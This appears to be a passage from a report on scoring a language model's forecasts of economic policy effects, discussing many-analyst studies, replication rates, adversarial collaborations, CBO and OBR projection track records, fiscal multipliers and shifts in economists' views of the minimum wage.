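Baicker and colleagues list several reasons why their results might not hold elsewhere. Oregon's low-income uninsured population had a different racial make-up from the country's. People who sign up for a lottery may expect to benefit more from insurance than those who don't. The lottery also covered only a small share of the state's uninsured, so it couldn't show what happens in a large expansion, when new patients fill a whole state's clinics. Office visits might then increase less because doctors have no free appointments.

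One check is to rebuild the original group inside a larger dataset. Wyse and Meyer restricted their national sample to adults below the poverty level, as in Oregon, and found a significant fall in deaths. Their estimate was within Oregon's interval, but this is weak evidence that the two studies agree, because the interval was wide enough to include almost any plausible effect.

Applying the result to Medicaid cuts also requires assuming that losing coverage has the opposite effect of gaining it. In their letter, Wyse and Meyer used evidence from people who gained coverage to predict about 10,000 extra deaths a year from the restrictions that the House of Representatives had proposed. Penn LDI's *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality Following Medicaid Disenrollment* reports 13.2 additional deaths per 1,000 people a year in one group that lost subsidies for prescription drugs. They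 were already on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, so their deaths can't resolve a question about working-age adults who lose Medicaid. A model's credence about the cuts needs to be scored on a separate question, using a reference that follows the people who lost coverage.

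## Many-analyst studies and adversarial collaborations

In Oregon, a lottery determined the comparison groups. Without a lottery, economists have to choose the comparison, the sample and the statistical model themselves, so the answer depends partly on who does the analysis. *Many-analyst studies* give many teams the same data and question to measure how much their answers vary.

### One immigration question, 73 teams

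In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from an international survey about whether governments should provide services such as housing and health care. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then ran its own analysis.

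Many of the estimates in Breznau and colleagues' study were close to zero, but they ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results. More than 90% of the variance remained unexplained even after Breznau and colleagues accounted for the decisions they recorded for each team.

George Borjas, one of the economists in the Mariel dispute, then re-examined the researchers' prior beliefs with Breznau in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). Before seeing any data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used 1,253 estimates from 71 teams, 31 of which favoured immigration and nine of which opposed it. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, they found that the difference between an anti-immigration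 team and a pro-immigration one was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed this because it adjusted for the teams' statistical choices, through which a team's views would affect its estimate. Suppose teams that oppose immigration tend to measure it by yearly arrivals, and this measure produces more negative estimates. Comparing only teams that used the same measure would then hide the influence of their views. They attribute about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five such choices.

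Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the result depends on a coding error. The adjustment for disciplines fits a separate average to each category of team. If a category contains only one team, the average absorbs that team's result, so it provides no information about ideology. Auspurg and Brüderl say that this effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and that the association is no longer statistically significant once those teams are included. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

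Both sides also tested many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient 10% significance level. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Each side decided which alternatives were reasonable, so neither result is independent evidence. The evidence for ideological bias looks weak, because only nine teams opposed immigration and the unadjusted gap between the two camps was small. It doesn't justify discounting an estimate because of its author's politics. But the estimates varied widely, whatever the reason.

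### One policy, three rounds

Analysts' results may also differ because the question is unclear. In an earlier experiment, 29 teams studied whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their results differed widely. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argued in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that this was mainly because the research question was unclear.

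Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested whether clearer instructions would reduce the variation between researchers' estimates. They recruited 146 teams to estimate how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the probability that eligible people work full-time. DACA is a US programme that since 2012 has given some immigrants who arrived as children permission to work and protection from deportation. Every team did the task three times, first with few restrictions. In the second round, the organizers specified who belonged in the affected and comparison groups. In the third, they also supplied a cleaned dataset with both groups marked.

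| Round | Median estimate (percentage points) | Middle half of estimates | Median standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions | +3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Groups specified | +3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Groups specified, data cleaned | +5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 1.8 | 64% |

Specifying the groups didn't make the estimates more similar, partly because only 20% to 25% of teams applied the definition of the affected group exactly. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, when the instructions said under 16. The range of the middle half of the estimates narrowed once everyone had the same cleaned data, but the overall fall in variance was not statistically significant, and a few estimates remained extreme.

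Teams that gave high estimates in one round did not reliably do so in the next. The highest correlation between rounds was about 0.2, which suggests that most of the variation came from decisions made in each round rather than from teams consistently leaning high or low. Researchers' backgrounds didn't predict their estimates well, and peer review had no consistent effect.

The World Bank blog post *Same data, same research design* gives a more favourable reading of the study, describing most of the results as consistent, if not identical. That is fair if the question is whether DACA increased full-time work, since over three-quarters of the estimates in every round were positive. But if the question were whether the increase was more than four percentage points, the median estimate would imply "no" in the first round and "yes" in the third. Part of that change may be due to the organizers'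 narrower definition of who was affected, which changed the estimand.

### A second error term

Standard errors cover sampling error, but not how much an estimate would vary if another competent team analysed the same sample. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

total standard error = √(sampling standard error² + between-team standard deviation²)

In the first DACA round, the median standard error was 0.7 points. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.7 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 if they follow a bell curve. Combining the two gives a total standard error of √(0.7² + 2.7²), or about 2.8 points, four times the reported median.

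Suppose a scorer uses one team's estimate of +3 points as the reference. The interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 1.6 to 4.4 with sampling error alone, and from −2.6 to 8.6 with both errors. If the scorer has no other evidence, the probability that the true effect is positive falls from almost 100% to about 86%. This calculation ignores the extreme estimates. It also counts a little of the sampling error twice, because the teams used different parts of the survey.

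In the third round, the between-team standard deviation falls to about 2.0 points, but the sampling error rises to 1.8 because the specified groups are smaller. The combined standard deviation is 2.7, almost the same as before. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner warn that, for this reason, the ratio of the spread between teams to the average standard error can mislead.

Averaging 145 usable estimates would reduce the between-team error to about 0.2 points if the teams' errors were independent. The sampling error of 0.7 would remain because every team used the same survey, and so would any mistake that most teams shared.

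Few policy questions will attract 146 teams. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, report that AI systems working as independent analysts cheaply produce a similar variety of analyses. A scorer could use such systems to estimate the between-team error for a particular study, but not if they run on the model being scored, because its credence and the reference could then share a mistake.

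### How often published results hold up

Large reproduction projects provide a rougher check on published estimates. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. When the team varied the analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign. In these reanalyses, the median effect size was 99% of the original.

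The abstract of an earlier draft, posted in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reports coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. A follow-up, *The Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science by Method and Field* (2026), covers 248 studies and more than 15,000 reanalyses. Its rates for each research method could help a scorer decide how much to trust a difference-in-differences estimate, for instance.

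Success rates are lower when researchers test the same claim on new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers in several fields, including economics and political science. They found a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success, so a question about whether a study "will replicate" has to specify a definition.

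These rates aren't directly comparable with Brodeur and colleagues' figures. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, which tend to shrink when researchers repeat a study. Their papers also date from 2009 to 2018, while Brodeur and colleagues' date from 2022 and 2023. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that many of the strongest transparency rules came after the earlier set of papers. A failed replication may also mean that the effect differs in another place or period.

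In Brodeur and colleagues' reanalyses, 28% of significant estimates lost their significance or changed sign, while the typical effect size hardly changed. A reanalysis is therefore usually less likely to change the answer to a question that resolves on whether an estimate exceeds a stated size than to one that resolves on whether it is significant, provided the threshold isn't close to the estimate.

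### How an adversarial collaboration works

Borjas and Breznau argued with Auspurg and Brüderl through a comment and a reply, after both sides had seen the data. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree on a test before they know its result. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a protocol for this in 2001, and Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted the method as a reform of social science. The main steps are:

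1. Each side states its position and its predictions, and checks that the other side has described them fairly.
2. The two sides design a test on which their predictions differ. They agree on the estimand, the data and the analysis.
3. Before seeing any results, each side writes down what every possible result would mean for its position, including the results it doesn't expect.
4. An arbiter whom both sides trust keeps these records and settles disputes about procedure.
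5. Both sides publish the results together, whoever turns out to be right, and state any disagreements that remain.

The best-known case is about income and happiness. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt in the moment, reported that happiness kept rising above that level. He and Kahneman then investigated the conflict together, with Mellers as arbiter.

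In a 2023 paper, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers used Killingsworth's data to test their hypothesis that the levelling-off was real but limited to an unhappy minority. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, but among happier people it kept rising. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had identified unhappy people well but couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness, because so many people gave the most positive answers. Killingsworth had missed the pattern because he looked only at average happiness.

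Both sides therefore had to revise their views. But the test used data that Killingsworth had already collected and analysed, so it was less demanding than a test of predictions about new data. It also measured how happiness varies with income, which isn't the same as the effect of a policy that gives people money.

There are few adversarial collaborations on policy effects. The economists in the minimum wage, Mariel and Medicaid disputes have mostly argued through rival papers. Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had disagreed about bias against women in academic science, reviewed the evidence together in 2023, but they asked whether the bias exists, not how a policy affects it. Borjas and Breznau's project partly resembles an adversarial collaboration, since Breznau initially doubted the link with ideology, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their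 politics predicted the results*. However, they were exploring existing data, and their main critics weren't part of the team.

### Scoring a model on the agreed test

An adversarial collaboration produces questions suited to scoring because the opponents have already agreed on the estimand, the reference and the threshold. The scorer has to collect the model's credences after the opponents fix the test and before the data arrive.

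Suppose two economists disagree about whether a state's next minimum wage rise will cause large job losses. They agree on a dataset and an analysis, and they agree to count an own-wage elasticity below −0.4 as large job losses. The economist who expects small losses gives that outcome a probability of 10%, her opponent gives it 60%, and the model gives it 20%. If the estimate is −0.1, their Brier losses are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04. The scorer can then compare the model's Brier loss with the economists', although one result is far too little to show who is better calibrated.

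The arbiter can also ask the model how each possible result would change its credence in the broader claim that minimum wages cause large job losses. The model's answer can't be scored as right or wrong, but it prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that an unwelcome result was irrelevant. The economists could allow for the between-team error by having several teams run the agreed analysis separately and using the median result.

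### Objections and replies

Researchers who agree to work with an opponent may be more moderate, or more confident, than those who refuse. In *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2022), Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues acknowledge that researchers are often reluctant at first, and propose making adversarial collaboration part of peer review. That would bring in more researchers, but the most committed opponents could still refuse or publish elsewhere.

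Participants may also explain away a result they dislike. After the 2001 collaboration, Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant. For this reason, the protocol lets each side propose a further experiment after the first. Clark and Tetlock also require both sides to accept the test in advance, so readers can see when someone abandons an earlier commitment. This problem matters less for scoring a model, because the agreed rule determines the answer even if the losing side disputes its wider meaning.

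Adversarial collaboration is harder to carry out on policy questions than in laboratory psychology. Clark, Tetlock and their colleagues argue that it is efficient compared with letting contradictory claims persist for decades. The minimum wage dispute has lasted that long, but economists can't arrange a new natural experiment the way psychologists can run another laboratory study. They may have to wait for a state to change its law, and then for several years of data.

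A test that both sides accept may be too narrow to provide much evidence about the original dispute. Clark and Tetlock reply that researchers working alone can already choose definitions that protect their theories, and that an opponent can stop them. This is a good answer to the worry about biased tests, but the agreed test may still be too narrow, and a model's score on it would then apply only to the narrow question.

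## Official projections and their track records

Adversarial collaborations on policy are rare, but budget offices routinely forecast the effects of policies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the effects of bills before the US Congress, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the UK economy and public finances after each Budget. Their forecasts have dates and numbers, so anyone can compare them with later statistics.

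Some forecasts also come with ranges, which a scorer can turn into credences. In July 2019, CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* gave a median estimate of 300,000 jobs lost in 2025 under a $12 federal minimum wage, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 800,000. If the remaining third splits evenly above and below that range, CBO's credence was about 83% that some jobs would be lost, 50% that more than 300,000 would be, and 17% that more than 800,000 would be.

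### Three errors in one number

A budget office starts from a *baseline*, its forecast of what will happen if policy stays the same, and adds the estimated effect of the new policy. The gap between forecast and outcome can therefore combine three errors:

- *baseline error*: the world would have differed from the forecast even without the policy;
- *effect error*: the policy did more or less than expected;
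- *later policy changes*, which official forecasts usually leave out.

Suppose an office expects 30 million people to be uninsured without a new law and forecasts that the law will insure 10 million of them, leaving 20 million uninsured. The actual number turns out to be 24 million. A recession may have added 3 million to the baseline, the law may have insured only 8 million, and a later law may have insured another 1 million. In that case, the office overestimated the law's effect by 2 million, but its forecast of the uninsured total was off by 4 million.

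Policy changes made after a forecast can be large. In March 2024 the OBR forecast UK government borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, and the outcome was £152 billion. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), part of the gap came from a decision that autumn to spend more on government departments. The OBR has to assume the government will keep to its stated policy, although it notes that later changes are "the rule rather than the exception".

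### The 2009 stimulus chart

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists working for President-elect Obama, published a chart of US unemployment with and without a stimulus package of about $775 billion. They expected unemployment to be 7.0% at the end of 2010 with the package and 8.8% without it. A copy of the chart with the actual rate added (Senate Finance Committee 2010) shows that unemployment with the stimulus was higher than the forecast without it, reaching 10.1% in October 2009 and still at 9.6% the following August.

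That doesn't prove the stimulus failed. Suppose unemployment stayed at 9.6%, 2.6 points above the forecast, until the end of 2010. The table divides that gap under three assumptions about what the stimulus did.

| Assumed effect of the stimulus on unemployment | Rate without the stimulus | Baseline error (points) | Effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered it by 1.8 points, as forecast | 11.4% | 2.6 | 0 |
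| None | 9.6% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Raised it by 0.5 points | 9.1% | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The chart fits every row equally well, so it can't resolve a question about the stimulus's effect. It does provide some evidence about the baseline, which would have been right only if the stimulus had raised unemployment by 0.8 points. Romer and Bernstein had also modelled a prototype rather than the law Congress passed in February. Before any results came in, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) identified part of the problem, objecting that the projection gave "no useful standard" for measuring them.

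Official estimates made after the event can still depend on the agency's own assumptions. In November 2009, CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* put the reduction in unemployment that summer at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. CBO's range in March had been 0.3 to 0.8. Unemployment had risen far more than forecasters expected between the two estimates, but the estimated effect hardly changed because CBO was still comparing the economy with its own estimate of what would have happened without the stimulus. A scorer who used the November figure as a reference would mostly be checking whether a model's credences were consistent with CBO's assumptions.

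### Recovering the effect error from many countries

Comparing forecast errors across many countries sometimes makes it possible to separate mistakes about the baseline from mistakes about a policy's effect, which one country's error doesn't allow. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, Blanchard and Leigh (2013) examined whether forecasters had underestimated the *fiscal multiplier* in European countries that cut spending or raised taxes after the financial crisis. The multiplier here is the fall in GDP for each euro of such austerity.

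To see how their method works, suppose forecasters assume a multiplier of 0.5. They expect 2% growth in country A, which plans no austerity, and 1% in country B, which is otherwise identical but plans austerity worth 2% of GDP. The true multiplier is 1.5, and a bad year also takes one point off growth in both countries. A grows by 1%, one point below forecast, while B shrinks by 2%, three points below forecast. The bad year affects both errors equally, so subtracting A's error from B's removes it and leaves two points. Dividing these by B's two points of austerity gives 1, the amount by which forecasters underestimated the multiplier.

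Blanchard and Leigh regressed growth forecast errors for 2010–11 on the austerity planned in early 2010 across 26 economies. The coefficient was −1.095, with a standard error of about 0.26, so each extra 1% of GDP in planned austerity went with GDP about 1% lower than forecast. They thought forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which implies a true multiplier of about 1.6.

The method fails if the countries planning the most austerity were also heading for the worst surprises for other reasons. Greece, for instance, had both deep cuts and a debt crisis. Blanchard and Leigh therefore adjusted for debts, bank stress and the default risk implied by market prices at the time of the forecasts, and the coefficient barely changed. Without Greece and Germany, which had the largest policy changes, it shrank to −0.776 but remained statistically significant. They also checked whether governments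 that planned more austerity had overshot their plans by more, since that would be a later policy change rather than an error about the policy's effect. Each planned point of austerity was associated with 1.06 actual points, so overshooting can't explain much of the result.

The Dutch forecasting institute CPB repeated the regression with revised growth figures and added two periods. It reports the OECD's objection that the result depends on including Greece and that forecasters erred mainly by assuming the euro crisis would fade.

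| Forecast period | Blanchard and Leigh | CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 | −1.31 |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| 2012–13 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 2013–14 | | +0.09 |
| 2014–15 | | +0.04 |

The fall towards zero could mean that multipliers shrank as the crisis eased or that forecasters learned from their mistakes. To check, Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis*, calculated the multipliers the European Commission had assumed from its published pairs of forecasts for the same country, one with extra austerity and one without. The assumed multiplier averaged about 0.25 in 2009–11 and about 0.67 in 2012–15, which is good evidence of learning.

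They also concluded that the true multiplier had stayed below 1, partly because forecasters had started from a lower figure than Blanchard and Leigh supposed. The lower start can't fully explain this, since a starting figure of 0.25 plus an error of 1.1 would still give 1.35, so their estimate of the forecasters' error must also be smaller. Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, argue that the regression must include actual as well as planned austerity. Using Commission forecasts from 2004 to 2019, they find that forecasters underestimated the multiplier mainly in 2011 and that it never exceeded 1.

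A claim that forecasters underestimated the effect of austerity early in the crisis would therefore resolve yes under all these studies, although the studies differ on how long the underestimation lasted. How a claim that the multiplier was above 1 resolved would depend on the study. Neither answer applies to a particular country, because the method estimates only an average across countries.

### Health insurance coverage

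The Affordable Care Act (ACA) expanded Medicaid, subsidized private insurance sold through new marketplaces, and penalized people who went without insurance. CBO later reviewed the projections it had made with congressional tax staff in March 2010 and May 2013.

| | March 2010 projection | May 2013 projection | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 65 with insurance, 2016 | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subsidies, 2014–15 | 14% too high | 14% too low | |
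| Subsidies, 2016 | 43% too high | 29% too high | |

Here "subsidies" means federal spending on people newly eligible for Medicaid and on marketplace insurance. Between the two projections, the Supreme Court let states refuse the Medicaid expansion. The 2013 projection accounted for that ruling and still overshot 2016 spending by 29%. CBO attributes its errors mostly to the economy and how people and employers responded to the law, and less to court rulings and later legislation. By that account, most of the error was in the baseline and the effect, but CBO's explanation doesn't separate the two.

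The coverage projections look good partly because mistakes cancelled out. In March 2015, CBO was still projecting 21 million marketplace customers for 2016, according to *Assessing ACA Marketplace Enrollment* by KFF, a health policy research organization. CBO later cut the figure to 13 million, and KFF expected the year to end with just over 10 million. Since the insured share was close to the projection, many of the people CBO expected to buy marketplace plans must have had insurance from somewhere else. CBO would have looked accurate on a question about the insured share but badly wrong on one about marketplace enrollment.

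CBO's review leaves out most other parts of the law because nobody can isolate their results in the data. This is a problem even for Medicaid enrolment, since some people who already qualified signed up only because of the ACA, and no record distinguishes them from those who would have signed up anyway. Other organizations had included such people in their projections, so CBO had to estimate that part of the "actual" figure when it compared its record with theirs.

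Congress later abolished the penalty for being uninsured, starting in 2019. In November 2017, CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* estimated that this would leave 13 million more people uninsured in 2027. CBO said at the time that it was revising its method. Inside Health Policy reported that CBO cut the estimate by a third in 2018, which makes it nearly 9 million. Medicare and Medicaid actuaries expected only 4 million fewer people to buy coverage, according to the Washington Examiner's *CMS actuaries break with CBO*.

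CBO made its revision before the penalty had disappeared, so it can't have learned from the result. Suppose a model had given 70% to the claim that repeal would leave at least 10 million more people uninsured in 2027. If the scorer used CBO's newest estimate as the reference, the model's Brier loss would have risen from 0.09 to 0.49 within months, only because CBO changed its method. The actual number of uninsured people in 2027 won't settle the claim either, because it will also reflect other changes to Medicaid and insurance subsidies since 2017.

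### Recent budgets and tariffs

In its 2026 evaluation, the OBR tried to separate the effect of the October 2024 UK Budget, which raised spending by more than it raised taxes, from baseline growth. It had forecast 2% growth for 2025, including about 0.6 points from the Budget, but the economy grew by 1.4%. Some critics had argued that the OBR underestimated the Budget's short-term effect. Since the shortfall was about as large as the expected boost, the OBR concluded that it probably had not.

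That conclusion is weaker than it looks because, as with the stimulus chart, it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. If the economy would have grown by 1.4% without the Budget, as the OBR roughly expected, the Budget added nothing. But the OBR also lists factors that may have made its baseline too optimistic, including US trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. If these had cut growth without the Budget to 0.6%, the Budget would have added 0.8 percentage points, more than forecast. The OBR acknowledges that it has no counterfactual and calls the analysis preliminary.

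The OBR also updates its *costings*, its estimates of how much each tax or spending measure will raise or cost. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) has one section on earlier measures and another on measures with highly uncertain costings. A scorer could use the second section to check whether a model is less confident about the measures that the OBR finds hardest to cost. The updated costings are still estimates, and even the growth figures may be revised. An earlier edition of the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* warns that the latest data are only an early draft of economic history.

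It is too early to judge most projections for the 2025 US tax law, because CBO normally looks ten years ahead. Tariff projections are also hard to judge because US trade policy has changed repeatedly since the 2024 election. Comparing projected tariff revenue with actual revenue would count every later change in rates as a forecasting error. A fair evaluation would first recalculate the projection using the rates that actually applied.

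### A forecast that never comes due

CBO has repeatedly projected the effects of a higher federal minimum wage. The table gives its central estimates.

| Year of projection | Federal minimum wage | Projected job losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $12 by 2025 | 0.3 million |
| 2019 | $15 by 2025 | 1.3 million |
| 2021 | $15 by 2025 | 1.4 million |
| 2023 | $17 by July 2029 | 0.7 million |

The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* quotes the 1.3 million figure and argues against taking it seriously. The 2021 estimate is from CBO's analysis of that year's Raise the Wage Act, and the 2023 estimate is from Maurer (2024), *Minimum Wage Proposal Would Reduce Poverty but Cost Jobs, CBO Says*.

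Congress never passed any of these increases, and the federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so no outcome can settle the dispute over the 1.3 million. CBO's prediction that 1.3 million jobs would be lost in 2025 applied only if the minimum rose to $15. It wasn't wrong because those jobs weren't lost, and it wouldn't have been right if a recession had eliminated that many. A question whose condition never occurs should therefore be void.

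The question can become void before its final date. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) projected the effects of a $17 minimum wage, assuming that Congress would pass the bill in April 2024 and that the minimum would rise to $9.50 that July. July 2024 passed without a rise, so nobody could test the projection as written, even though its last step was still five years away. If Congress adopted $17 later, the rise would start from different wages and follow a different schedule, so it would need a new question. State increases can test related claims, but their effects may differ from those of a national rise.

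### A baseline to beat and a bank of questions

A scorer can use official projections as a baseline for a language model. CBO and the OBR both aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so a central estimate works roughly as a 50% credence that the outcome will be higher. In March 2024, the OBR forecast UK borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25. Borrowing exceeded that amount, so the OBR's implied credence of 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25, while a model's credence of 80% would have a loss of 0.04. But if the model's credence was higher only because it accounted for likely new government spending, the model would have beaten the OBR at predicting politics, which the OBR wasn't trying to do. For a fair comparison, the scorer should ask about borrowing under the policies in force in March 2024 and adjust the outcome for later decisions.

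The model also needs to answer on the same date as the budget office, with the same information. If it has access to the official projection, it can match the baseline by copying it, so only an improvement on the projection shows that the model has added anything.

Past projections can also supply ready-made questions. The ACA review provides several, such as whether at least 91% of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016 (no) and whether that year's subsidies would come within 20% of the 2010 projection (no). But a current model may have been trained on the review, and telling it to answer as if it were March 2010 doesn't remove that knowledge. Old questions are therefore safer for testing the scoring procedure than for testing the model. Unresolved projections are better for testing the model. The OBR's October 2024 forecast is convenient because it runs for five years and the OBR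 plans to keep checking it as new data arrive.

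## Predicting what experts will conclude and predicting what is true

When no study or official projection can settle a question, a scorer may let experts decide it. For example, she could ask a model whether minimum wage rises reduce the employment of low-wage workers, then resolve the question by polling economists in 2035. But a model can be right about whether the effect is negative and wrong about whether most economists in 2035 will say it is, or the reverse.

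### From a claim to a verdict

Experts have a *false-yes rate*, a, which is the probability that they say yes when the claim is false. Their *false-no rate*, b, is the probability that they say no when it is true. If a forecaster's credence in the claim is p, her credence in a yes verdict should be

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term is the chance that the claim is true and the experts get it right, and the second is the chance that it is false and they get it wrong. With p = 0.2, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the terms are 0.18 and 0.16, so her credence in a yes verdict should be 0.34. Almost half of that comes from the chance that the experts are wrong.

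If experts reach a yes verdict on 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones, a forecaster who is certain that a claim is false should still give a yes verdict a 20% probability, and one who is certain that it is true should give it only 90%. A forecaster's credence in the claim equals their credence in a yes verdict only when both are two-thirds.

The formula assumes that the experts reach a verdict, and they may not. In 2013 the Clark Center asked its US panel whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Of the panelists, 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. Economists could also agree without answering yes or no. Marginal Revolution's *The New Consensus on the Minimum Wage* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that the effects vary between workers and that employers respond in ways besides cutting jobs.

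Suppose experts reach a verdict 80% of the time if the claim is true but only 50% of the time if it is false, because a clear loss of jobs is easier to demonstrate than the absence of any loss. When they do reach one, their error rates are the same as before. The forecaster with a credence of 0.2 in the claim should then expect:

- a yes verdict with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.224;
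- a no verdict with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.336;
- no consensus with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44.

If the scorer voids questions without a consensus, 40% of the remaining verdicts will be yes (0.224 out of 0.56), twice the forecaster's credence in the claim. It is better to count "no consensus" as an answer, ask for the probabilities of all three answers, and add up their squared errors.

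### What a verdict-only score rewards

Suppose half of a set of 100 claims are true, and experts reach a verdict on all of them with the error rates above. They will get about 15 wrong. A model that assigned 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one would have an average Brier loss of about 0.15 against the verdicts. A model that predicted every verdict perfectly would have a loss of zero, even if it had no information about the economy itself. Scored against the truth, the first model would have a loss of zero and the second a loss of about 0.15.

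The incentive also affects a model that is uncertain. If its credence in the claim is 0.2 and it reports 0.2, its expected Brier loss against the verdict is 0.244. Reporting 0.34, its credence that the verdict will support the claim, lowers that to 0.224. The Brier loss is still a proper scoring rule here, but it elicits the model's honest credence about the verdict, which the scorer uses to resolve the question.

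The scorer can separate the two predictions by asking for both the model's credence in the claim and its credence that experts will reach a yes verdict. A model that answers 20% and 34% is predicting that experts will lean towards yes more than the evidence warrants. A model that answers 34% to both gives the labour-market claim itself a higher credence, but a score based only on the verdict can't distinguish the two models.

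The verdict will show how good the second number was, but it doesn't directly check the first. Suppose another model answers 5% and 34%. If its false-no rate for experts is also 0.1, its answers imply a false-yes rate of about 31%. Both models get the same score, and the verdict doesn't show which of them is right about the claim. To judge the gap between a model's two numbers, the scorer needs an independent estimate of how often experts err.

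One way to get such an estimate is to have experts vote on claims shortly before a large randomized trial reports. For instance, a panel could have voted in 2008 on what Oregon's lottery would show. This may overstate the error rates, because a panel that votes in 2035 will have more evidence. A researcher could also create a known effect by deleting 3% of the restaurant jobs from some states' records, then give all the states' data to analysts who don't know which records were changed. A panel would then read the analyses and vote. The replication rates in section 6 are a poorer guide because they describe single papers, and experts can discount a weak paper.

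These estimates will be imprecise. If experts wrongly said yes to six of 30 false claims, the false-yes rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. For a credence of 0.2 in the claim, the matching credence in the verdict could then be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.49. (A later section uses such rates to correct scores for verdict errors.)

### Economists' changing views on the minimum wage

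The history of one survey question shows how much expert opinion can change. In 1976, researchers asked American economists whether "a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers". Of the 211 who responded, 90% agreed or agreed with provisos, according to Econlib. In January 1987, a New York Times editorial, quoted in the Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021), claimed "a virtual consensus" that a higher minimum would price poor workers out of jobs.

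Later surveys of the American Economic Association's members repeated the 1976 statement word for word. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compares four of them, leaving out the 1976 survey because its sampling method was different. The last column of the table gives the share who agreed outright that incomes in the US should be more equal.

| Survey | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree | Incomes should be more equal |
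|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 51.4% |
| 2020–21 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% | 65.2% |

Whether the verdict was still yes in 2021 depends on whether agreement with provisos counts. If it does, 65% of respondents agreed, a clear majority but just short of the 67% that Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez require for general agreement. Fewer than a third agreed without provisos.

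The wording of the statement stayed the same, so it can't explain the decline. Economists may have had different minimum wages in mind, but politicians were debating $15 during the last survey, which should have made agreement more likely.

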